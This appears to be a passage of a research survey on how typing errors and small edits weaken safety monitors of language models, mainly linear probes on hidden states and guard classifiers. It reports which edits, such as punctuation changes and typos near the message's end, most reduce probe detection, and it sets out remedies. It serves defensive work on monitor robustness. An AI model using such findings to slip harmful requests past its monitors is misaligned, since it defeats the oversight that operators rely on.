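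An altered request is worrying when the main model recovers its meaning and the guard doesn't. Guard models are usually smaller to save money, and Yang and colleagues found that smaller models of a family recover fewer words in their early layers. But size isn't decisive. In Li, Wu and Liu's comparison, Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter classifier from Meta, flagged most of the altered harmful requests sent to models of about the same size, and it raised the refusal rate for harmless prompts by less than one percentage point.

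### How a typo displaces the vector that a probe reads

A probe on the main model's hidden states avoids this mismatch because it reads what the main model has already computed. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) cites an estimate that probes also need about a million times less computation than a separate language model used as a monitor. But a probe's output depends on the exact hidden-state vector. *Latent Undertow* tests how ordinary typing errors affect that vector and the probe's decisions.

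David and colleagues replaced letters with ones from neighbouring keys in 100 ordinary prompts and measured how far the hidden state at the altered token turned, at four depths in each of three models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They used only typos that left the number of tokens unchanged, so the clean and altered states came from the same position. The average angle was 43° to 56°, a cosine of 0.73 to 0.56, while the length of the vector hardly changed. For a linear probe with direction w, reading a clean state h and an altered state h′ of the same length R, the angle θ limits how much the score can change:

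|w · (h′ − h)| ≤ |w| · 2R · sin(θ/2)

At 50° the vector has moved by 0.85R, and at 5° by 0.09R. These distances set only an upper limit on the change in score, because movement perpendicular to w doesn't affect the score.

The angle showed no consistent trend with depth. If a model repaired a typo by returning to the clean vector, the angle should shrink in later layers, as the cosine in *Word Form Matters* suggests it does for mildly scrambled words. The two results are not directly comparable, because *Word Form Matters* reads the last token of a word, while the altered token here may come earlier, before the model has seen the whole word. The paper that measured the angle also has no baseline for unrelated words at the altered token. Its only baseline, 34.6°, is the average angle between different prompts at the end of the message.

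In all three models, the shift fell below 15% of its size at the typo within about ten tokens. Two typos close together produced about 1.6 times the shift of one. A neighbouring-key typo ten tokens before the end of the message turned the vector at the end by only 4.7°. Changing the final question mark, one token before the end, to a full stop turned it by 7.9°. Changing it to a slash turned it by 26.4°, or 76% of the difference between two unrelated prompts.

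The fading doesn't by itself show that the model corrected the word. Each later position mostly represents its own token and the ones around it, so changing a distant word would have a limited effect there. The effect of replacing "France" with "Greece" might fade just as fast, although the replacement changes the meaning of the question. Comparing how fast the two effects fade would separate the repair of an error from dilution.

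David and colleagues trained a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B to separate harmful messages, including attempts to inject instructions, from harmless ones. The probe read the last layer at the last token of the user's message. The data were 168,440 messages from 29 public datasets. On clean messages, the probe detected 97.4% of the harmful ones at a threshold that flagged 1% of the harmless ones. With an average of 3.3 small edits per message, it detected 85.4%, a loss of 12.0 percentage points. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the loss was only 2.8 points.

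Only two of the five possible edits were misspellings. The others changed capital letters or final punctuation, and most fell near the end of the message, where this probe reads. The 12-point drop is therefore an estimate for several small errors clustered near the end, and three typos scattered through a long message would probably cause a smaller drop. A more complex classifier reading the same position lost 12.5 points, so the weakness comes from where the probe reads.

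The model itself may handle such errors. When asked for the capital of "Crance", Llama-3.1-8B pointed out the probable mistake and answered Paris, yet its hidden state at the end of the question was 44.2° from that of the clean version. A misspelled word's state can carry the same meaning as the clean word's state and still differ from it, because it also carries other information, such as the fact that the word contains an error. Suppose the clean state is (1, 0), the misspelled one is (1, 1), and only the first entry holds the meaning. A later layer that reads only this entry gets the same meaning from both, although the vectors are 45° apart. A probe that learned the weights (1, −0.4) from clean text, where the second entry stood for something else, gives the clean state a score of 1 and the misspelled one 0.6, so with a threshold of 0.8 it misses the misspelled message.

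### Repairing the probe

A probe can read more than one position. David and colleagues compared five probe designs on messages with edits clustered near the end and on messages with a typo in every second word. The table shows how many percentage points of detection each design lost at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Probe | Edits near the end | Typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 12.0 | 6.9 |
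| Average of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Average over all tokens, after a small neural network | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Learned weighting of all tokens | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.5 | 3.9 |

Combining positions by any method nearly eliminates the loss from edits near the end, because one displaced vector hardly affects the result. When half the words contain errors, averaging over the whole message does worst, since it gives damaged positions the same weight as the others. Probes that learn how to weight tokens, or select the strongest ones, do better. The last-token probe loses less in this test than it did when the edits were clustered near the end, because the errors are spread out.

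Retraining the last-token probe on messages with random typing errors raised its detection of altered messages from 85.4% to 93.8%, recovering 8.4 of the 12 points lost. Its accuracy on clean messages stayed the same. The probe needs training examples with errors similar to those users will make.

The third remedy is to have the probe read from a later position. The system appends about 30 tokens of fixed, neutral text after the user's message, and the probe reads the last of them, where most of the effect of a nearby typo has faded. The model has already stored the keys and values of the user's message, so it only has to process the added tokens. The system then discards the added tokens, and the model writes its answer from the original state. After retraining at the new position, the probe detected 99.3% of clean and 98.7% of altered harmful messages. Placing the added text in a separate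 system message roughly halved the remaining shift. The extra time for a single request was under 4 milliseconds.

These results come from messages like those in the training data. When the researchers held out one dataset at a time and tested on it, the probes did much worse even without typos. On the seven datasets that contained both harmful and harmless messages, the last-token probe detected 38.9% of harmful messages at a 1% false-alarm rate, and 47.2% with the added text. The cluster of typing errors lowered detection by 3.5 points without the added text and 4.5 with it. On unfamiliar data, the added text improved detection but gave no extra protection against typos. The losses are small partly because a probe that already misses most harmful messages has fewer detections to lose.

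*Prompted to Discriminate* tested added text only on benchmarks that the probe had not seen in training. A 29-token instruction to classify the message consistently improved detection. Most of the gain in ranking harmful messages above harmless ones came from the classification format, and naming the actual categories improved precision when few false alarms were acceptable. This is better evidence that added text helps with new kinds of message, but the gain comes from prompting the model to judge the message, a separate effect from moving the probe away from a typo.

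Operators can combine a probe with a separate classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) found that the errors of a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and a separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers. On conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, a system that combined a probe with a small classifier could be more robust than the classifier alone, using about a hundredth of the compute. The combination should suit misspelled text, because misspellings hide words from the classifier but shift the vector that the probe reads. The two could still fail on the same messages, for example when the text is too damaged for either the classifier or the probed model to recover the words. The study didn't measure their errors on misspelled text separately.
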